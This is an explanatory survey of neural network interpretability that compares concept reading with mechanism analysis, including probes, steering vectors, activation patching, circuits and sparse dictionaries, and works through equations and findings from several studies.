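# Combining concept reading with mechanism analysis in neural network interpretability

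## What concept reading and mechanism analysis each do

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. This is hard for large language models because training sets their billions of weights automatically, and nobody can tell by looking at the weights why a model wrote one sentence and not another. Researchers instead study the activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces an answer, in two main ways. In concept reading, a researcher starts with an idea people already have, such as positive sentiment or truthfulness, and searches the activations for a pattern that shows whether the idea is present. In mechanism analysis, a researcher starts with something the network does, such as choosing "is" over "are", and works out which components compute that choice and how.

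### The transformer as a running sum

Both kinds of work lean on the same picture of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and carries the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what happens next as reading from and adding to a shared channel. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, so that the vector at the end is a plain sum:

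$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{output} + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} \text{output}$$

A final matrix turns this vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, through a wide layer of nonlinear units, its neurons. Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. For a head with weight matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, the vector it adds at position $i$ is

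$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \text{softmax}(x^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x)$$

The number $A_{ij}$ measures how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$. Of the head's weight matrices, only the query and key matrices affect it, so this QK part determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, the OV part, determines what the head copies from the attended positions and in what form it arrives.

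Because a head's QK and OV parts are separate, it can make mistakes that are predictable from the algebra. Elhage and colleagues found heads in small models that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK part makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV part then raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". Since neither part has access to all three words together, the same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

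Their equations omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step that comes before each layer takes its input. Their worked examples are toy models with one or two layers and no MLPs, because they had much less success in understanding MLPs. The additive description also holds for full-size models. The coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get the same outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect a concept to lie along a single coordinate, so researchers doing concept reading look for it along any direction in the space.

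### Reading a concept

Sentiment is a convenient example. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, wrote short film reviews from a template ("I thought this movie was …, I …ed it"), half with positive words and half with negative ones. They ran a small model, GPT-2 Small, on each review and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. Call that vector $a$. The simplest way to get a concept direction from such recordings is the difference in means, the average over the positive set $P$ minus the average over the negative set $N$:

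$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} a_p \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} a_n$$

A linear probe is another way to find the direction. It is a classifier, here a logistic regression, that estimates the probability of a positive review as $1/(1+e^{-w \cdot a})$. Training adjusts the weight vector $w$ to separate the two sets, and the direction is $w$ scaled to length one. In the model's first layer, the two methods gave almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 99.1%. A random direction had a cosine similarity of 0.5% with either one.

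Once we have a direction, we read a new text by taking the dot product $d \cdot a$. Tigges and colleagues scored ordinary web text this way and took the tokens with the highest and lowest 0.1% of scores. The sign of the score agreed with a sentiment label from GPT-4 in 80% of cases for the difference in means and 89% for the probe, though these figures are somewhat uncertain because the labels received only a cursory human check. A small test on negation gives stronger evidence that the direction tracks more than whether individual words are positive or negative. In a phrase like "don't doubt it", the word "doubt" starts out negative, but by the tenth layer its score on the difference-in-means direction had flipped in 89% of 27 such examples.

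Steering uses the same vector to change the activations instead of reading them, by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model is writing, $a' = a + \alpha d$. Tigges and colleagues started from a glowing review and added larger and larger negative multiples. The completions grew steadily more hostile and stayed mostly coherent. But they were wary of the method, because a large enough multiple moves the activations to values they never reach in normal use.

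A difference in means can summarize the average sentiment contrast very well and still miss most of the difference between a particular positive sentence and its negative counterpart. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote good and bad versions of 221 everyday events, each in eight styles (formal, casual, for children, for specialists and so on), and took the difference between the two versions' representations in models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Differences averaged over tone or audience aligned closely with a single shared direction, with a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975. For individual pairs, that direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference, and part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. The averages align more closely because averaging cancels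 whatever differs from pair to pair.

The method also works for concepts with less obvious labels. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied it to concepts including honesty, power-seeking and emotion. They mostly took differences between paired activations and extracted the main axis of variation with principal component analysis, which needs no labels. Typically, 5 to 128 examples were enough, and needing so few is much of the method's appeal. They also warned that a direction that reads a concept well may not control it well.

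### Tracing a mechanism

After "The teacher" a language model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use this pair to explain activation patching, the basic experiment of mechanism analysis. One first runs the model on the plural and stores its activations. Then one runs it on the singular, but at a single component, say one neuron, one overwrites the activation with the stored value from the plural run. Everything downstream carries on from the altered value. The measure of interest is

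$$m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$$

which equals the difference between the two logits, because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. The component's effect is the change that the swap brings about:

$$\text{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

IE stands for indirect effect, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets. Suppose $m$ is −4 on "The teacher" and rises to −1 when one neuron is set to its value from the plural sentence. The effect is 3, so that neuron evidently carries much of the model's information about grammatical number. An effect of zero is harder to interpret. The component may be irrelevant, or a backup component may compensate when the original changes. Swapping activations also can't detect the role of anything the two sentences share. A neuron that registers "a verb comes next"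 has the same activation in both runs, so swapping it has no effect, even if the model's output depends on it.

Patching costs one run of the model per component, which becomes hopeless when there are hundreds of thousands of them. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with a straight-line estimate, the gradient of $m$ at the component multiplied by the size of the swap:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

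Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. The estimate is only as accurate as the linear approximation it relies on. Marks and colleagues found that it underestimated true effects in the earliest parts of the network, and in their own experiments they summed gradients taken at ten points between the clean and patched values.

The components that score above some threshold, together with the connections between them, make up a circuit: a part of the network which, so the claim goes, carries out the behaviour. To test the claim, one keeps the circuit running normally and fixes everything outside it at average values taken over the dataset. Marks and colleagues define the circuit's faithfulness as

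$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average score of the whole model, $m(C)$ is the score with only the circuit $C$ intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every component fixed at its average. A value of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than a model with no information about the particular sentence. The ratio can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer.

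Circuits small enough for a person to understand tend to have modest faithfulness scores. For agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like …"), Marks and colleagues set the threshold high enough to leave 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand, and that circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) criticize the measure itself. Faithfulness scores depend on the details of the ablation, so they are hard to compare unless the method is reported. A circuit that matches the model well on average over a task can also match it poorly on individual sentences.

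### Features from a dictionary

In early work, the nodes of a circuit were whole attention heads or neurons. These turned out to be poor units of meaning because many of them are polysemantic. For example, a single neuron may respond to pictures of both cats and cars (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*). A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction nearly at right angles to the others. The concepts interfere little with each other as long as few are active at a time.

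Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this packing. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each dictionary feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ and an activation $f_i(x)$; $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part that the sum doesn't capture. Training penalises both the size of the error and the total feature activation. The second penalty pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero on any one input. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions.

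A transcoder has the same form and a different target. An autoencoder's features add up to the vector it started from. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and aims at the layer's output:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, u_i + c + \varepsilon'(x)$$

The activations $g_i$ depend on the layer's input, and the directions $u_i$ belong to its output. A transcoder can therefore replace a step of computation, whereas an autoencoder only redescribes a vector at one point in the network. This partly fills the gap that Elhage and colleagues left at the MLPs, because a researcher can trace an earlier feature through the layer to a later one without going through polysemantic neurons.

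Both tools are imperfect. In the small model that Marks and colleagues studied, $\varepsilon(x)$ accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, and even a small error can strongly affect a model's output. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4's activations were replaced with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. People or other language models also have to name the features by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly, and this procedure is known to produce plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

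### What is missing from each

A probe with high accuracy is evidence that the activations contain information about a concept. It does not show which components put the information there or whether any later component uses it. Probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so Sharkey and colleagues would use them only to generate hypotheses. Steering shows a little more, because if adding the concept's vector changes the text, something downstream responds to it. But the experiment does not show which heads or MLPs respond, or whether they respond to the same direction without steering. Both methods also find only the concepts researchers look for, so someone has to think of "sentiment", for example, before collecting reviews to study it.

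A circuit has the opposite gap, since it shows which components pass information along but not what that information represents. Tigges and colleagues also traced the film-review task through GPT-2 Small and found a circuit of nine attention heads. Two of them write information to the residual stream at the last occurrence of the word "movie", and later heads read it when the model produces its verdict. Patching shows that this information affects the answer. But the information could be sentiment, the particular adjective, or something about films, and choosing between these requires an account of what the vectors represent. Dictionary features help provide that account, to the extent that their names are accurate.

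The names "top-down" and "bottom-up" for the two approaches come largely from Zou and colleagues, who used "top-down" in the subtitle of their October 2023 paper and borrowed the contrast from neuroscience. On what they call the Sherringtonian view, cognition is the product of connections between individual neurons, and explanation works upwards from those connections. Researchers who take the Hopfieldian view instead study the activity of whole populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues placed mechanistic interpretability in the first group and their own work in the second. They also doubted that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, since many networks keep working after entire layers are removed. That inference seems too quick, because redundancy, such as backup attention heads, makes a circuit harder to find but does not show that there is no circuit.

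Other researchers adopted the two labels without the judgment that came with them. *Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents the two approaches as complementary views of the same object, and Bereska and Gavves used the same labels in their review that year. In the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou said that combinations of the two could be interesting but did not elaborate. Sharkey and colleagues instead count both as mechanistic interpretability, with one finding roles for given components and the other finding components for given roles. They also point out that circuit work begins with a task defined by a human, so even the bottom-up approach starts from a human concept.

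"Middle-out" is an informal label for work that starts at an intermediate representation and traces back to its causes and forward to its effects. Tracing back is feasible because the residual stream is a running sum of component outputs. Its dot product with a concept direction is therefore also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP (layer normalisation aside), and one can see which terms are large.

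Researchers have combined concept reading and mechanism analysis in four ways. Some take a concept direction and look for the components that produce or use it, either across many texts or, with an attribution graph of dictionary features, for one prompt at a time. Others use dictionary features in place of raw activations as the basis for probes and steering vectors, or as the nodes of circuits. A third group starts with an effective steering vector and traces its influence through the network to find the circuit that carries the effect. A fourth group uses causal abstraction, starting with an explicit algorithm and checking whether swapping the value of one of its variables has the same result as swapping part of the network's activations.

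## Whether the direction that reads a concept is the one the model uses

On short film reviews, Tigges and colleagues got almost the same direction from a linear probe as from a difference in means. But the two methods often give different directions, because only the probe accounts for how activations vary within each set of texts. Neither method uses the network's later layers, so neither can establish which direction those layers respond to.

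### Why the best classifier departs from the mean difference

Suppose that activations with the concept follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_1$, and activations without it follow one with mean $\mu_0$. Both have the same covariance matrix $S$, which records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together. The best possible classifier compares the two probability densities at an activation $a$:

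$$\log\frac{p_1(a)}{p_0(a)} = -\tfrac12 (a-\mu_1)^T S^{-1}(a-\mu_1) + \tfrac12 (a-\mu_0)^T S^{-1}(a-\mu_0) = (\mu_1-\mu_0)^T S^{-1} a + \text{const}$$

The terms that are quadratic in $a$ cancel because the classes share $S$. What remains is a dot product with the vector

$$w = S^{-1} d, \qquad d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The classifier direction $w$ is parallel to the mean difference $d$ when the noise is equal in every direction or when $d$ is an eigenvector of $S$. Otherwise, the correlations in $S$ rotate $w$ away from $d$.

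Two coordinates are enough to see the rotation. Let the mean difference be $(1, 0)$, and let both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each class. Then

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1}d = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the classifier points about 42 degrees away from the mean difference. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so on its own it carries no information about the concept. But it rises and falls with the noise in the first coordinate, and subtracting 0.9 times its value cancels most of that noise. Along $d$ the class means are one standard deviation apart, and along $w$ they are 2.3 apart. With a threshold halfway between the means, $d$ classifies 69% of examples correctly and $w$ 87%.

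If the later layers respond only to the first coordinate, steering with a step of length one along $d$ moves that coordinate by 1, while the same step along $w$ moves it by 0.74. The step along $w$ also changes the second coordinate, which may disturb something unrelated. But the later layers could instead have learned to subtract the noise, as the probe does, and then $w$ would be the stronger steering vector. The covariance argument therefore explains why the two directions differ, but not which one the model uses. Determining that requires intervening on the activations.

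### Three interventions on a direction

Let $u$ be a candidate direction of length one. A researcher can add it, remove it by projection, or patch only the component of the activation that lies along it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{add:}\quad & a' = a + \alpha u \\
\text{remove:}\quad & a' = a - (u \cdot a)\,u \\
\text{patch:}\quad & a' = a + (u \cdot a_{\text{source}} - u \cdot a)\,u
\end{aligned}$$

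Adding $u$ is ordinary steering, so it can show that later layers respond to the addition but not that they rely on $u$ when nothing is added. Any large enough addition also changes the output somehow, so the experiment needs a comparison with a random direction that disturbs the model equally.

Removal tests whether the behaviour depends on the component along $u$. If the behaviour breaks down, the component carried something the behaviour depends on, though that may be another concept that overlaps with the intended one. If the behaviour survives, the model may not use $u$, or it may have the same information in other directions. In the two-coordinate example, $w$ is the best direction for detecting the concept but a poor one for erasing it. Removing the component along $w$ leaves the class means 0.67 apart, and a new probe can still classify about 60% of examples correctly. Removing the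 component along $d$ leaves only the second coordinate, where the two classes are identical.

Patching sets the component along $u$ to the value it has on another input, for instance using the value from a positive review while the model processes a negative one. Unlike the value produced by a large steering step, this value occurs in normal use. If this small patch reproduces most of the effect of patching the whole activation, $u$ carries most of the relevant difference between the two inputs at that point. The new value may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the activation, and the patch can produce false positives by activating a normally dormant pathway. Like any activation patching, it also misses whatever the two inputs share.

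### Probing and steering between the two directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested addition along a continuous family of directions that runs from the classifier to the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \propto (S + \lambda I)^{-1} d$$

Increasing $\lambda$ weakens the correction for correlated noise and moves the direction toward the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, the direction is 24 degrees from the mean difference at $\lambda = 1$ and 5 degrees from it at $\lambda = 10$. The extra term also makes the covariance matrix invertible when it has thousands of dimensions and is estimated from fewer examples than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker express $\lambda$ in multiples of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension.

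They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using TruthfulQA questions for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They scored probing by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. For steering, they measured how far the added vector moved the model towards the true answer over the best false one, or towards words like "great" over words like "terrible". A longer vector usually has a larger effect, so they compared all directions at lengths that gave the same side effect, measured as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

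Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest much closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. The ranges in the table include every direction within one standard error of the best.

| Concept and model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Steering effect at $\tau$, relative to mean difference | Same, with matched texts |
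|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | $\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

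The last column comes from a control in which Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering. In the main experiment, the sentiment probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt had only the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". That mismatch could have partly caused the gap, or its absence. In the control, steering still favoured directions closer to the mean difference in all six cases. For sentiment the gap widened, so much of the sentiment probes' apparent success at steering came from the mismatched texts. The value for Gemma on truthfulness is odd because dropping the instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's own effect from 0.56 to 0.19, which makes the other directions look strong by comparison.

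The angle between each direction and the mean difference accounts for much of this pattern. Near the probe end, the cosine of that angle was only 0.25 to 0.46. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the steering curve by assuming that only the part of each push along the mean difference has any effect. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00, although the prediction was too low throughout for Gemma. This is decent evidence that the later layers of these models mostly don't respond to the noise correction that makes a probe accurate.

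Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gives 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best steering range lay further towards the mean difference in 59 of them, though in four of those the two ranges overlapped. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where adding the mean difference did not steer the model. Neighbouring layers of the same three models are hardly independent tests, but the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of layer.

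It is less certain which direction steers best. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27 to 56% in the main experiment, but with matched texts the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, there was no clear gain at the main layer, but some other layers showed one. Llama and Qwen also showed a gain when Sadeghi and Becker rotated the activation towards the direction instead of adding the direction to it. However, their rotation had a gate that let intermediate directions act more strongly on the task texts than on the neutral ones, so this comparison favours intermediate directions. In practice, it makes sense to check a probe direction before steering with it, and not to assume that the mean difference is optimal either.

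The separation between detecting a concept and steering it is sharpest in Gemma, where the mean difference barely detects truthfulness (AUROC 0.60) or sentiment (0.63), yet adding it changes both. The size of this gap evidently depends on the concept. It is smallest for a third concept, whether the model will fail to produce a correct answer to a factual question. On questions where the model's wrong answers were unstable, probe directions for this concept steered 73 to 100% as strongly as the mean difference.

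Probes and steering vectors also behave differently when moved between models. A steering vector is a displacement, so a linear map from model A's activations to model B's can be applied to it directly. A probe scores activations, so using A's probe in B requires mapping B's activations back to A, which is equivalent to multiplying the probe by the transpose of the reverse map. Sadeghi and Becker fitted both maps on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC, while the transferred steering vectors, which were mean differences, kept 44 to 93% of the target's own steering effect. Probes did better in 11 of 12 pairings of models and concept, but AUROC has a ceiling, and on a scale without one they did better in only 9. The maps also fitted the concept texts much less well than neutral text, which could account for part of the steering loss. Nine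 of the 12 pairings were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

### A signal that predicts success but does not produce it

When a probe for truthfulness or sentiment steers badly, researchers can usually find a better direction nearby. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for such a direction for correct reasoning and did not find one. They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on a version of Countdown, a game in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the player can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. The model writes out its search step by step, including the points where it abandons an attempt and goes back.

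Linear probes predicted from the activations whether the final answer would be correct. They did better than chance early in the search and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then steered with the probe directions, with differences in means, and with vectors optimised directly to make correct final answers more likely. They varied the layer, component, token position and strength. When they steered attention heads on 256 new problems, a difference in means at best corrected 5 answers and spoiled 4, and an optimised vector at best corrected 5 and spoiled 3. Steering all 22 heads with probe directions corrected 3 answers and spoiled 7. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

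The failure of the optimised vectors matters most, because they were built without a probe and so correlated noise can't explain it. Nwadike and colleagues suspect that correctness has a nonlinear structure in the activations, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that the signal is a consequence of how the search is going. Improving the search means choosing different numbers to combine, and the right choice differs from problem to problem, so one fixed vector seems unlikely to supply it. The counts are too small to rule out a slight benefit, and results from a tiny model trained on one game may not hold for large models.

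Nwadike and colleagues also tested whether steering keeps the target within reach after the next move, and again found no consistent gains. They give $6 \times 75 = 450$ as an example of a move that makes the target unreachable, but a solution still exists, since $450 - (3 \times 10 - 50 \div 10) = 425$. Their reachability labels may therefore not be fully reliable, though the results on final answers don't depend on them.

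### Predicting whether a steering vector will work

Steering can fail even when the vector is a difference in means. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. One set measures a preference for immediate rewards by asking whether the model would take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For roughly a third of all questions, the vector made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

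Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict these differences. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual activation differences that it averages. When the individual differences scatter widely, as Du and colleagues found for sentiment, their mean describes few of them well. The other is how far apart the two classes lie along the mean-difference line, relative to their spread:

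$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12 (s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

Here $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of each class after projection onto the line. Behaviours with higher agreement or higher $d'$ had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. In Braun's less steerable example, a logistic regression separated the classes almost completely even though they overlapped heavily along the mean-difference line, so high probe accuracy is a poor predictor of steerability.

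Better training prompts did not fix the problem. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions and worked examples. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but they worked about equally well and tended to fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that the failures come from how the model represents the behaviour rather than from flaws in the training data. The evidence is correlational and comes from one layer of one model. Gemma's mean difference is also a counterexample to the idea that a direction must separate the classes well to steer the model, since it separated them poorly but moved the truthfulness measure about as far as Qwen's did.

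*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the model's output matrix as the predictor. The method, known as the logit lens, takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer, applies the final normalisation and output matrix as if the network ended there, and checks which token ranks highest. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which that token is the correct answer. The method needs no training. The reasoning is that the output step is roughly linear, so adding a steering vector adds roughly that vector's logits, and a vector that gives the target word a high logit should make the word more likely.

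Billa compared the highest score at any layer with the strongest steering effect for 24 concepts, each with two possible answers. The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Some of this correlation is a floor effect, because concepts that score near zero also steer near zero. Without those concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and 0.84 to 0.93 in three others. In Gemma-2-2B, choosing the layer with the highest score gave close to the best possible effect for four of five groups of tasks, but only 0.1% of the best effect for geography. A logistic regression probe, by contrast, classified with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

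Billa attributes failures at such layers to nonlinear encoding, because a small nonlinear network could recover the answer there when the logit lens could not. That explanation fits poorly with the success of a linear probe. The information seems to be linearly readable but not yet aligned with the direction of the output word.

The method probably works best for concepts that are themselves the next word. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, steering worked only at late layers. At layer 22 it changed the completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France", but at layer 13 it had no effect. For truthfulness, however, Sadeghi and Becker found that the mean difference steered best around the middle of each network, and that its effect faded towards zero in the upper layers of Llama and Gemma. A vector for "Paris" can act on the output almost directly, whereas one for truthfulness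 presumably has to pass through later attention heads and MLPs that turn it into a preference for one answer over another.

An experiment on the direction is not enough to identify those components. In the two-coordinate example, one head might read the first coordinate and another the noise-corrected combination, but a steering experiment would measure only their combined effect on the output. Steering also doesn't identify the earlier components that write the concept into the residual stream, or those that write the correlated variation that a probe subtracts. In the Countdown model, it is still unknown whether any later component reads the correctness signal.

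## Finding the components that write a concept direction

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the score along a concept direction is a sum as well. Let $r$ be the direction, scaled to length one, and let $x$ be the residual stream at one token position and layer. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the vectors that the embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs have added up to that point, then

$$r \cdot x = r \cdot (c_1 + \dots + c_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r \cdot c_i$$

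Each term $r \cdot c_i$ is the direct contribution of one component. A single run of the model gives all of them, without patching or gradients.

Suppose that an imaginary model has only five components before the layer where we read sentiment. We score the last token of a positive review and of a matching negative one:

| Component | Positive review | Negative review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
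| Embedding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Head A | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Head B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| MLP | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Head C | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Score | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The MLP adds almost as much on the negative review as on the positive one, so most of its contribution is a constant unrelated to sentiment. It would look like the second most important component if we measured only the positive review, which is why researchers usually compare two sets of texts and trace the difference. Head C writes against the direction and makes the two reviews harder to tell apart. Because its contribution to the difference is negative, heads A and B together supply 107% of the difference. Researchers who report what percentage "the top two heads explain" therefore need to specify how they count negative terms.

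The result also depends on which direction we trace. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the probe subtracts 0.9 times a coordinate that carries only noise. On any one text, a head that writes only to that coordinate contributes nothing along the mean difference, but it may contribute a lot along the probe direction.

### Following a head back to its sources

A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution splits further, into one term for each source token $j$:

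$$r \cdot h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \left( r^T W_O W_V\, x_j \right)$$

Head A's 2.4 might come from 1.9 at "wonderful", 0.4 at "loved" and 0.1 at all other tokens. The bracket is again a dot product, this time between $x_j$ and a new direction $r' = (W_O W_V)^T r$. Whatever lies along $r'$ at "wonderful" ends up along $r$ at the last token. The vector $x_j$ is a sum of component outputs, so we can calculate $r' \cdot c$ for every earlier component at "wonderful", pick the largest, and repeat the step for that component until we reach the embeddings or the contributions become negligible.

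This procedure traces what the head copies, but not why it attends to "wonderful". The attention score multiplies the query at the last token by the key at "wonderful", so explaining it requires a separate trace for each. An MLP's contribution can be split over its neurons, because each neuron adds a fixed vector times its activation. But the nonlinearity makes it difficult to trace a neuron's activation back to its inputs, which is one reason to use the feature-level attribution graphs of the next section.

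Layer normalisation makes the backward steps approximate. In many models a head receives $\gamma \odot x_j / s(x_j)$ instead of $x_j$, where $s$ is the root mean square of the vector's coordinates and $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each coordinate. If we fix $s$ at its value from the run, the contributions still add up exactly. But $s$ depends on every component, so removing one component rescales the contributions of all the others, and we can no longer predict the result of the removal from the original contributions.

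Some models also normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) traced one such model, OLMo-3, from the research institute Ai2. When the calculation left out this normalisation, the components' contributions added up to 3.05 times the true total. Multiplying each output by its measured scale brought the ratio to 0.9999. Checking that the contributions add up to the score takes little work and catches this kind of mistake.

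### The sentiment circuit

The 2023 sentiment study by Tigges and colleagues is still a good example of how much work a full trace takes. Besides the probe and the difference in means, they used three other methods to find the direction. These were the vector between the centres of two activation clusters, the main axis of variation, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimises a direction so that patching along it changes the output as much as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

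The directions were similar, but their effects differed more. In a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, Tigges and colleagues patched only the component along each direction and counted how often the predicted sentiment flipped. Patching along the DAS direction flipped the prediction for every template review and 54% of phrases from real film reviews. The difference in means flipped 82% of the template reviews and 17% of the real phrases, and a random direction flipped at most 0.6% of either. DAS had an advantage on the template reviews because it was trained to produce this effect, but its lead on real phrases suggests that the simpler methods missed part of what the model uses.

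Tigges and colleagues found the heads by starting from the output rather than the direction. They measured the logit difference between words like "great" and words like "terrible", and worked backwards through GPT-2 Small with path patching. Path patching is a form of activation patching in which the experimenter swaps a component's output only as it arrives at a chosen receiver. With the final output as the receiver, patching each of four heads reduced the logit difference by at least 5%: 10.4, 10.1, 9.2 and 8.5, where the first number is the layer. Heads 10.4, 10.1 and 9.2 attended mostly to the adjective and the verb of the review. Head 8.5 attended mainly to the word "movie" near the end of the prompt, and 9.2 attended there too.

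Heads 8.5 and 9.2 read from the word "movie", which is the same in every review, so any information there that differs between reviews must come from other words. Path patching with these two heads as receivers identified heads 7.1 and 7.5, which attend from "movie" back to the adjective and verb. Swapping their outputs changed the logit difference by 7% and 4%, respectively. Lowering the threshold added three heads with weaker versions of the same behaviours, completing the circuit of nine.

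Tigges and colleagues then used the direction to study what information the circuit carries. They swapped the circuit's activations at the adjective and verb between positive and negative reviews. Swapping the full activations reversed the model's answer in 97% of cases and reduced the logit difference by 75%. Swapping only the component along the sentiment direction reversed the answer in 58% of cases and reduced the difference by 55%. Most of what the circuit uses is evidently sentiment along this direction. The rest could be the particular adjective, or sentiment that lies along other directions.

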